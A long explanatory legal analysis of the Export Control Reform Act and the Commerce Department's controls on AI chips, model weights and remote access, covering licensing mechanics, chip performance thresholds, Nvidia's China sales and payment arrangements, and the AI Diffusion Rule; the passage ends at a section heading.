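# The Export Control Reform Act and Its Reach over AI Chips, Model Weights and Remote Access

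## How United States export control law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the Act) governs exports of American goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department uses it to license exports of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since January 2025, the department has also invoked the Act to claim control over trained AI models, foreigners' access to two models that run on their developer's servers, and foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Whether the Act supports these newer claims depends mostly on a few defined terms and on how a license requirement arises.

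### Who makes the rules

The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce. Congress has delegated part of that authority to the executive branch, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a Congressional Research Service report. The Act is in sections 4801 to 4852 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. Section 4812 directs the President to control exports of "items" under United States jurisdiction, whoever sends them, and section 4801 defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. Section 4812 also covers Americans' activities anywhere in the world in six fields, such as missiles and foreign military intelligence.

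Congress made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for the daily administration of export controls, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work. In 1985 the Reagan administration separated the bureau's functions from the office that promotes exports. Under separate systems, the State Department licenses weapons exports and the Treasury Department administers economic sanctions.

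The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (the Regulations), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Exporters work mostly from the Regulations, but the Regulations and the Act can differ in scope. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part that sets out what the Regulations cover, BIS notes that it is describing how far it has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. A company can therefore argue either that the Regulations do not cover its activity or that they do but exceed the authority Congress gave BIS.

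BIS can also move quickly by issuing final rules without first asking the public for comments. It cited section 4821(a) of the Act as its authority to do this in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A common form is the interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered any comments. The rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, 2026, with comments open until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than itself, with both drafting and directing the rule.

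### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a company in California sells AI chips to a data center operator in Malaysia. It first asks whether the chips are "subject to" the Regulations, meaning that BIS claims jurisdiction over them. They are, because BIS claims jurisdiction over every item in the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is. Chips from a factory in Taiwan may also be subject to the Regulations. BIS claims foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, generally 25 percent of their value, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. It also claims certain foreign products made directly with specified American technology or software, so a chip can need an American license without ever entering the United States. The Regulations don't cover published information, published software or the results of fundamental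 research. An item can be subject to the Regulations without needing a license, and most of the work is finding out whether it needs one.

The company next looks for the chip's control number on the Commerce Control List. This is a code such as 3A090 for advanced chips or 4A090 for computers that contain them. The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). In January 2025, BIS created an entry for model weights, 4E091, which classified them as technology. It deleted that entry in November 2026. Items with no entry of their own get the catch-all label EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

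A chip's listing depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. TPP is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000.

Whether an exporter needs a license also depends on the destination. BIS requires one to send 3A090 chips to countries in its Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 lists the countries under a United States arms embargo, including China. BIS did not extend the requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil until November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as an unacceptable risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used AI, because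 an executive order changed the term.) So the California company needs a license, but it can qualify for an exclusion if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the company reports the sale.

A sale to a country outside those groups can still require a license because of who the buyer is. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license for these chips wherever it takes delivery. BIS also attaches license requirements to particular parties named on its public lists, such as the Entity List. A September 2025 rule would have extended those requirements to affiliates of listed companies, but BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027.

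The license requirement also depends on the intended use. Since November 2026, the seller has needed a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the Regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

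An exception may remove a license requirement. Fergusson and colleagues describe one, Strategic Trade Authorization, that lets exporters send many listed items to low-risk countries without a license if the buyer signs a statement accepting the conditions. Fewer exceptions are now available for AI chips because the November 2026 rule abolished several that BIS had created in January 2025, though BIS kept one for advanced chip manufacturing.

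A company that needs a license and has no license exception applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which cannot charge a fee. BIS has nine days from registering the application to decide it, return it or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may each review it, and a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. When departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. The President has no deadline, but all the earlier steps together should take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for further information that was requested.

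The standard of review often matters more than the timetable. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS expects to refuse the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, while "case-by-case" review carries no such presumption. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from the first standard to the second, subject to conditions listed in the Federal Register. For instance, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Section 4815 also requires Commerce to deny a license, whoever the buyer is, if the export would significantly harm the American defense industrial base.

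Each criminal violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison for an individual, or both. Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

### The terms for moving an item

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | A company ships chips from California to Malaysia. |
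| Reexport | Sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another | The Malaysian buyer resells the chips to a firm in Vietnam. |
| In-country transfer | A change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country | The Malaysian buyer hands the chips to another company in Kuala Lumpur. |
| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An engineer in Texas shows chip design files to a colleague on a work visa. |
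| End-use control | A license requirement that depends on what an item is for or who will use it | A seller needs a license for ordinary computers because it knows they will go to a missile program. |
| Is-informed letter | A letter in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for stated transactions | BIS writes to one chipmaker about sales of one chip to one customer. |

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. An employer needs a license to share technology with a foreign person if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4 percent of its total, and about 44 percent of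 them concerned Chinese nationals. BIS also applies this rule abroad, so an American firm's London office makes a deemed reexport if it shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* limits deemed exports to transfers of technology and source code, the program as people write it, "but not object code", the version that machines run. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. Letting a foreign colleague run a compiled program in an American office is therefore not a deemed export, as long as the program does not reveal technology or source code.

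### The is-informed letter

BIS publishes most license requirements, and they bind every exporter. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor that sells the same product to the same customer may need no license. According to BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), the letter specifies which items or activities now need a license, what policy BIS will use to review applications, and how to apply. A recipient that goes ahead without a license faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as any other violator.

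BIS also sends milder letters. In a "red flag" letter, it warns a company that a customer may have passed goods on illegally, and in a "supplier list" letter, it names foreign parties that deserve a closer look. Both oblige the company to investigate before it sells, but neither creates a license requirement by itself.

The letter's main basis in the Act is section 4813(a)(15), which directs the Secretary to maintain processes for informing persons, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation or order, that they need a BIS license to export. This could mean that a notice informs a company of an existing license requirement or, more broadly, that the notice creates the requirement. BIS takes the broader view, and its guidance describes the letters as notices of "supplemental" license requirements.

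Other parts of the Act support both readings. Section 4817, on emerging technologies, lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control, which suggests that Congress thought a notice could itself be a control. But in section 4813(e), a parallel provision on help to weapons programs, Congress added that people who receive no notice must still obey the license requirement, so the duty there plainly does not depend on notice. Congress also wrote only "to export" in paragraph 15, although the paragraphs on licensing and prohibitions include reexports and in-country transfers. The broad reading seems more natural for exports from the United States. It is less secure for transactions entirely abroad, where BIS would have to rely on the Secretary's general power to require licenses.

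### Weights, hosted models and rented chips

AI developers train a model by running large amounts of data through chips and adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model's output improves. The weights and the code that runs them make the model work, and anyone who has the weights file can copy it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them private (closed-weight models) and usually sell access to a hosted model. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model hosted in Virginia, only the answer travels to Paris. Customers can also rent chips in someone else's data center and use them to train their own models. Chips shipped abroad and weights files sent to a foreign server cross a border, but a customer using a hosted model or rented chips gets much of the benefit while the hardware and the provider's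 weights stay where they are. Congress defined exports, reexports and transfers mainly in terms of items that move or change hands, so remote access fits those definitions badly.

### From temporary laws to a permanent one

Modern export controls began in 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment. The Export Control Act of 1949 set up the first comprehensive peacetime system to protect the domestic economy from shortages, further foreign policy and guard national security. Congress loosened the system in 1969 and again in the Export Administration Act of 1979, from which today's Regulations descend.

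These laws had expiry dates, and Congress often failed to renew them in time. When the 1969 act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War statute. After lapses in the 1980s and 1990s, his successors used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The system depended on that law from 1994 to 2018, except from November 2000 to August 2001, when a renewal was in force. Controls based on end use also grew in the 1990s, after the first Bush administration shifted its attention from the Soviet bloc to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

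President Trump signed the Act on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization law. It has no expiry date. Congress repealed most of the 1979 act but kept the existing Regulations in force, so the rules for exporters stayed largely the same. BIS still refers in part 734 to the "Export Administration Act". Congress also kept a limit from the emergency years. Under section 4813(b), Commerce generally may not use the Act to control anything the 1977 law bars the President from regulating, including informational materials.

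The main actions on AI since then are these:

- October 7, 2022: BIS released its controls on advanced computing chips, the starting point for BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- January 13, 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule took effect, covering advanced chips and closed-weight models, with compliance due from May 15, according to JD Supra.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
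- June 12, 2026: The developer Anthropic suspended two models after Commerce barred foreign nationals' access, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule took effect, and with it BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

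## The general power over exports and the chip controls built on it

BIS's controls on AI chips rest mainly on five sections of the Act, 50 U.S.C. 4811 to 4815. Congress stated its policy in section 4811, gave the President power over exports in section 4812, listed the Commerce Secretary's powers in section 4813, and covered administration and licensing in sections 4814 and 4815. Congress did not mention chips or AI in any of these sections, so the controls depend on how broadly their general wording is read.

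### What Congress authorized

Section 4811 sets out export control policy in ten paragraphs. The first allows the government to use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary to keep other countries from making military gains that would harm American security, to significantly advance American foreign policy, or to meet international obligations. Congress then listed more specific purposes, such as keeping items out of weapons programs, preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights. It also called for technological leadership, cooperation with allies, restraint in controls that the United States imposes alone, and a system that exporters can understand and predict.

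Section 4812 gives the President power over items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The President must also control the activities of United States persons in six fields: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". The last field covered only military intelligence until Congress widened it in December 2022, according to an amendment note in the U.S. Code. United States persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the country. Because this power covers activities, an American engineer may need a license to help a foreign missile program even if the work uses no American goods. Making AI chips is not one of the six fields.

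Section 4813(a) gives the Secretary sixteen powers. BIS uses paragraph 1 to keep the Commerce Control List, paragraph 5 to require licenses and attach conditions to them, and paragraph 14 to create exceptions. Paragraphs 2 and 4 let the Secretary list dangerous foreign persons and end uses and restrict exports to them. Congress tied that list to one part of the Act's policy, section 4811(2)(A), which covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. An end-use control with a purely commercial aim would therefore need another basis in the Act. BIS would probably turn to paragraph 16, which lets the Secretary take any other necessary action "not otherwise prohibited by law".

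Section 4815, on licensing, requires Commerce to decide applications promptly, keep applicants informed and give reasons for a denial. Commerce must deny an application if the export would harm the defense industrial base. Congress defined that harm as a reduction in the supply of products the government needs for national security, in the domestic production of items that came out of federal security research, or in the employment of workers whose skills the government's suppliers need. Section 4815(c) bans license fees, a ban that became important once the government began asking Nvidia for a share of its sales.

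### The "all of the objectives" clause

Paragraph 11, the last in section 4811, allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten policy paragraphs.

Taken literally, this would make most controls unlawful, because the objectives conflict. A ban on selling chips to China may slow its military, but it also reduces the sales of American companies, whose competitiveness Congress treated as a matter of national security in paragraph 3. A license requirement for chips does nothing for joint operations among NATO forces, another listed purpose. Congress is very unlikely to have meant to create a licensing system and forbid nearly every use of it.

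A more workable reading is that BIS must weigh the objectives together and may not act for a purpose outside them. This would still rule out, for example, a control meant only to raise money, since Congress did not list revenue among the objectives.

The clause seems to have had little effect on how BIS writes its rules. When BIS relaxed its policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, it said in the Federal Register that the change was necessary for the security benefits of American leadership in AI. It cited sections 4812 and 4813 as its authority but did not work through the objectives in section 4811. An exporter who thinks BIS skipped a step will also struggle to get a court to rule on it, because Congress exempted BIS's work under the Act from the usual judicial review.

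*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a student note from Berkeley's law school, gives the economic provisions more weight and treats them as a restraint on the Act's power. It argues that controls on AI hardware have brought limited benefits and that future AI controls should be narrow. That is a reasonable case to put to BIS or Congress, but a court would find such a restraint hard to enforce without a clearer standard than the Act's ten competing goals.

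### How BIS measures a chip

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, as an interim final rule. The rule created control numbers 3A090 and 4A090 and required a license to send the listed chips and computers to China. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to modernize its military, including its nuclear weapons, and to carry out abusive surveillance. The listing has the firmest basis in the Act of all the chip controls, because BIS's reasons match several purposes in section 4811 and section 4813 plainly includes a power to list items and require licenses for them.

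BIS also used the 2022 rule to restrict Americans who help Chinese plants make advanced chips. This needed more justification, because chipmaking is not among the six fields in section 4812. BIS reasoned that the work could end up supporting weapons programs, which the section does cover.

In 2022, 3A090 covered a chip if its speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but the same computing power for AI work.

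BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test and relying on total processing performance (TPP), the same product of speed and bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result. It counts a combined multiply-and-add step as two operations, as chipmakers usually do. It ignores "sparsity", a method of skipping zeros that lets manufacturers advertise twice the speed.

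Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, so its TPP is the same. That TPP is more than three times BIS's main threshold, which stayed at 4,800.

A threshold on TPP alone would have let companies sell several small chips to do the work of a large one. BIS therefore added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now falls in the top class if its density is at least 5.92. A lower class begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

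These are the approximate results for some well-known chips, using the manufacturers' published speeds:

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Position under BIS's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,370 | Just below the 3A090 thresholds |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,990 | Just above the main threshold of 4,800 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,800 | Far above the main threshold |
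| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,800 | Below the 21,000 limit that BIS set in January 2026 for easier review |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,900 | Just below the 21,000 limit |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Above the 21,000 limit |

The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Europe. In January 2025, BIS introduced worldwide licensing and country caps under the AI Diffusion Rule, which it has since withdrawn.

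### The letters to Nvidia

BIS has also controlled Nvidia's sales through individual notices. On August 26, 2022, six weeks before the first chip rule, the government told Nvidia it needed a license to send the A100, the H100 or systems containing them to China or Russia. The notice also covered future chips that matched the A100. In October 2023, the government told Nvidia that the new rule's requirements applied to it immediately, although other companies had until mid-November.

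The most legally significant notice came on April 9, 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to fall just under the 2023 thresholds. BIS did not change 3A090, so a competitor would not have found the new requirement in the Commerce Control List. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The administration reversed the halt three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

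The 2022 and 2023 notices mostly imposed requirements earlier than BIS's public rules did. The H20 notice depends much more on the broad reading of section 4813(a)(15), and that reading is weakest for H20s shipped directly to China from a factory in Taiwan.

### Chips from foreign factories

Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a control on goods leaving the United States would miss many of them. BIS reaches them through its claim over goods made with American technology, known as the foreign direct product rule. For an AI chip, the analysis has four steps:

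1. Measure the chip. It must be powerful enough to fall under 3A090, or sit in a computer that falls under 4A090.
2. Trace its production. The rule applies if the chip is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, meaning that someone used that technology or software directly to produce it. It also applies if the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, is itself the direct product of such technology.
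3. Find out where the chip is going. The seller must know that it is bound for a country or company within the rule's scope.
4. If the chip meets all these tests, it is subject to the Regulations, and the seller must check whether the shipment needs a license, just as an American exporter would.

A seller shipping an H100 from Taiwan to Shanghai needs a license because Nvidia designed the chip with American technology. The rule can also cover an equally powerful chip that a Chinese company designs and orders from the same factory, even though the designer, the factory and the shipment are all foreign. It applies if the factory uses, for example, an etching machine that is the direct product of controlled American technology. Advanced factories outside China generally have such machines, so BIS can claim control over most of the chips a Chinese designer might order abroad.

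Supporters of this reach can point to section 4812, which covers shipments "by United States persons or by foreign persons". Congress also gave the President power over reexports, which include deliveries from Taiwan to China. The Commerce Department had used some version of the rule since 1959, and when Congress kept the existing Regulations in force in 2018, it did not narrow the rule. Cremean adds that policymakers drafted the Act broadly to leave room for agency interpretation.

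The main objection concerns the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which Congress did not define. If an item is subject to American jurisdiction whenever BIS says it is, the phrase places no limit on BIS's power. American courts also presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Congress clearly meant to cover foreign people and foreign shipments, but was less clear about foreign goods.

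Other parts of the Act give the objection some support. In section 4813(d), on weapons, Congress extended licensing to items "not subject to control under this subchapter", but only for United States persons. In section 4813(a)(6), it contrasted a "foreign item" with a controlled one. The rule was also much narrower when Congress left it in place in 2018. BIS expanded it in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei and again in 2022 for AI chips, so Congress's silence in 2018 cannot amount to approval of the current version.

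Foreign governments have raised a similar objection under international law. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested, and a Dutch court ordered one company to deliver its goods despite the American ban.

BIS has the stronger argument for chips that American companies design, because the chip depends directly on American technology and its shipment fits the definition of a reexport. The claim is weaker when the only American link is a machine in the factory. A court might still accept it, since a narrower rule would let any buyer escape the controls by commissioning its own design. But the court would be relying more on the Act's purpose than on its words.

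### The January 2026 change in license review

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced for China and Macau in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a higher memory bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

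To get this treatment, an applicant must certify several things beyond the volume limit and the customer screening:

- Sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- No military user, weapons program or party on BIS's restricted lists will receive the chips or remote access to them.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not transfer model weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission.
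- An independent American laboratory will check samples from each shipment in the United States.

The condition on weights lets BIS restrict a trained model without first deciding whether weights are an item under the Act. Section 4813(a)(5) supports the condition fairly well, because Congress allowed "conditions or restrictions" on foreign persons as well as Americans in connection with a license. But BIS can enforce such a condition only where someone needs a license.

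Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that go to China from a third country and for sales to Chinese companies elsewhere. To qualify, an H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on its way to China.

Commerce approved sending about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The figures became public because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under the Act to release the license records, as the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) explains. Nearly 580,000 of the chips were H200s. If the 50 percent volume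 limit, which counts American shipments since a chip's launch, applied to all of them, Nvidia would have to ship about 1.16 million H200s to American customers before it could send them all.

Far fewer chips had arrived by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was restricting purchases too. In August it let in limited deliveries under its own import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

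Congress has since asked how BIS settled the sale conditions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, reports that Teter told investigators Kessler had sent him proposed security conditions around early 2026. Teter said he passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, collected their edits and presented their position on an interagency call. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The Act does not forbid BIS from consulting buyers or working quickly. But if the "all of the objectives" clause requires BIS to act for the Act's purposes, a challenger would use this sort of evidence.

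### The government's share of Nvidia's China sales

The government has made two arrangements to collect money from Nvidia's sales to China, and they take different legal forms.

In August 2025, President Trump announced that the government would receive 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from selling H20s in China. According to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025), Trump had first asked for 20 percent and recalled telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something". AMD agreed to pay the same share on its MI308 chip. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses did not include the payment as a condition. In mid-August, Commerce was still working out the legal details, according to Fortune (2025). The arrangement was therefore an informal bargain with no published rule behind it.

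For the H200, the government turned to a tariff. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers on December 1, 2026, that Trump first asked for 50 percent, Huang proposed 15, and Trump decided on 25. On January 14, 2026, the day before BIS's new review policy took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a President adjust imports that threaten national security.

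Dong (2026) explains in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the duty works together with BIS's rule. BIS requires the H200 to be sent to the United States for testing, and the duty applies when it arrives. Trump exempted chips for American data centers, research and almost every other domestic use, so the duty in effect falls on chips bound for China. BIS did not mention a payment in its rule.

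Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, alleges that the administration chose this form to avoid a legal problem. He says that Teter objected to the H20 payment and that the President then "designed a way to get around the Constitution" (Palmer, 2026, *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony*). Meeks is a political opponent describing closed-door testimony, though the order of events is consistent with his account.

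#### The ban on license fees

Under section 4815(c), "no fee may be charged" in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a license or other authorization. One former official described this to Export Compliance Daily as a ban on any fee in connection with a license. The statute's wording is slightly narrower because it refers to applications, not to licenses or the sales that follow. The government could therefore argue that a share of later revenue is not a fee for considering an application.

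That argument is weak for the H20. Trump said he wanted the money because "I'm giving you a release", which makes the payment the price of a favorable decision. A promise to pay if an application succeeds is still connected with the application's consideration. The government might call the payment voluntary, but a company that expects a refusal unless it pays has little choice. The government might also defend the payment as a license condition under section 4813(a)(5), but courts usually apply a specific ban over a general power to set conditions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also finds no statutory basis for the H20 payments.

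The tariff is harder to bring within the ban because importers owe it under a separate statute and BIS does not collect it. Dong, who works for a legal advocacy group, replies that the separation is only formal because a company must pay the duty to use the license. Huang's testimony supports Dong's argument by describing a licensing mechanism that allowed Nvidia to ship chips in return for payment. But a court might hold that an import duty is not a license "fee" and leave challengers to contest the tariff under section 232. Dong thinks the tariff is also unlawful under that section, because the President was raising money from exports and not adjusting imports.

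Critics call the payments both fees and taxes. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished a fee for a particular service from a tax that raises general revenue. A percentage of sales is unrelated to what it costs BIS to review an application. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune (2025) that 15 percent of revenue was about as standard a tax as there is. If the government called the payments a tax to avoid calling them a fee, it would need Congress's authority to tax, and it had no such authority for the H20.

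#### The ban on export taxes

Even Congress cannot authorize a tax on exports. The Constitution's Export Clause states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center regards the 15 percent payment as effectively an export tax and thinks such a tax appears unconstitutional. The closest precedent is probably a 1998 Supreme Court decision, which the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* also raises. The Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports. Like Nvidia's payments, the fee depended on the value of the goods, which the Court considered a poor measure of how much an exporter used the ports.

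The H20 claim is weaker because those chips go to China from Taiwan and, as the Cato Institute points out, may not count as exports "from any State". The administration sent the H200s through the United States so that it could collect an import duty. Those chips therefore do leave from the United States, which gives challengers a better argument under the Export Clause.

The government can answer that the duty falls on imports, which the Constitution allows Congress to tax. It could cite *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), in which the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for export. But that tax applied whether or not the cheese left the country, while the H200 duty exempts nearly all the chips that stay. Dong relies on *Thames & Mersey* (1915), in which the Court struck down a tax on insurance for export voyages because it was in substance a tax on exporting. The H200 duty seems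 closer to the insurance tax, although neither case concerned goods that the government had required to enter the country.

Huang told lawmakers that if the government allowed Nvidia to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China and asked for the same 25 percent share, Nvidia would pay it. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is well above the January 2026 limits, so BIS would have to change its review policy or approve the sales despite a presumption of denial.

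## The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide chip licensing and its rescission

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 applied to particular countries and to companies from them. In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, officially titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule extended licensing to every country and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. BIS has never taken its licensing power over chips further. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before exporters had to comply with it, and removed most of it from the Regulations eighteen months later. Parts of it remain in force.

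### Who could buy, and how much

Under the rule, a seller needed a license or an exception to export a top-class 3A090 chip, such as the H100, to any foreign country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. How easily the sale could go ahead depended on where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent was headquartered.

BIS listed eighteen close partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company from one of these places could generally buy chips there without a license, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The company had to certify that it would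 not, without BIS's permission, pass the chips to companies from outside the list or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, the other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau. That presumption also covered their companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Each of the other countries could receive licensed chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 through 2027. This group included India, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore, as well as NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap allowed about 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of the newer B200s. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and deny applications after that.

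The cap was the same for India as for Luxembourg. BIS could raise it by up to 100 percent for a country whose government promised to protect the chips, but it had listed no such countries when it published the rule.

Small buyers could use a license exception for low processing performance, which let a company outside the embargoed group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, directly from exporters. These purchases apparently did not count toward a country's cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Another exception let private companies receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them, but not to train models.

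Large data-center operators could apply to become "validated end users", which meant accepting security requirements in return for a standing authorization. BIS offered two kinds:

- Universal status was for companies from the United States and the eighteen partners. It let them build data centers in any country outside the embargoed group, but they could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the partner countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
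- National status was open to companies from the capped countries. Each approved company had its own allowance in each country where it operated, separate from the country's cap.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 of them abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have been in capped countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia.

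| Limit in the rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One low-volume buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One capped country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One capped country with security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | Up to 100,000 |
| One operator with national status in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
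| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

By 2027, one validated operator could have held more than six times as much computing power in a country as all the ordinary license holders there combined. BIS deliberately set low country caps to push companies toward validated status and the American security standards that came with it.

### Why BIS wanted licenses for sales to friendly countries

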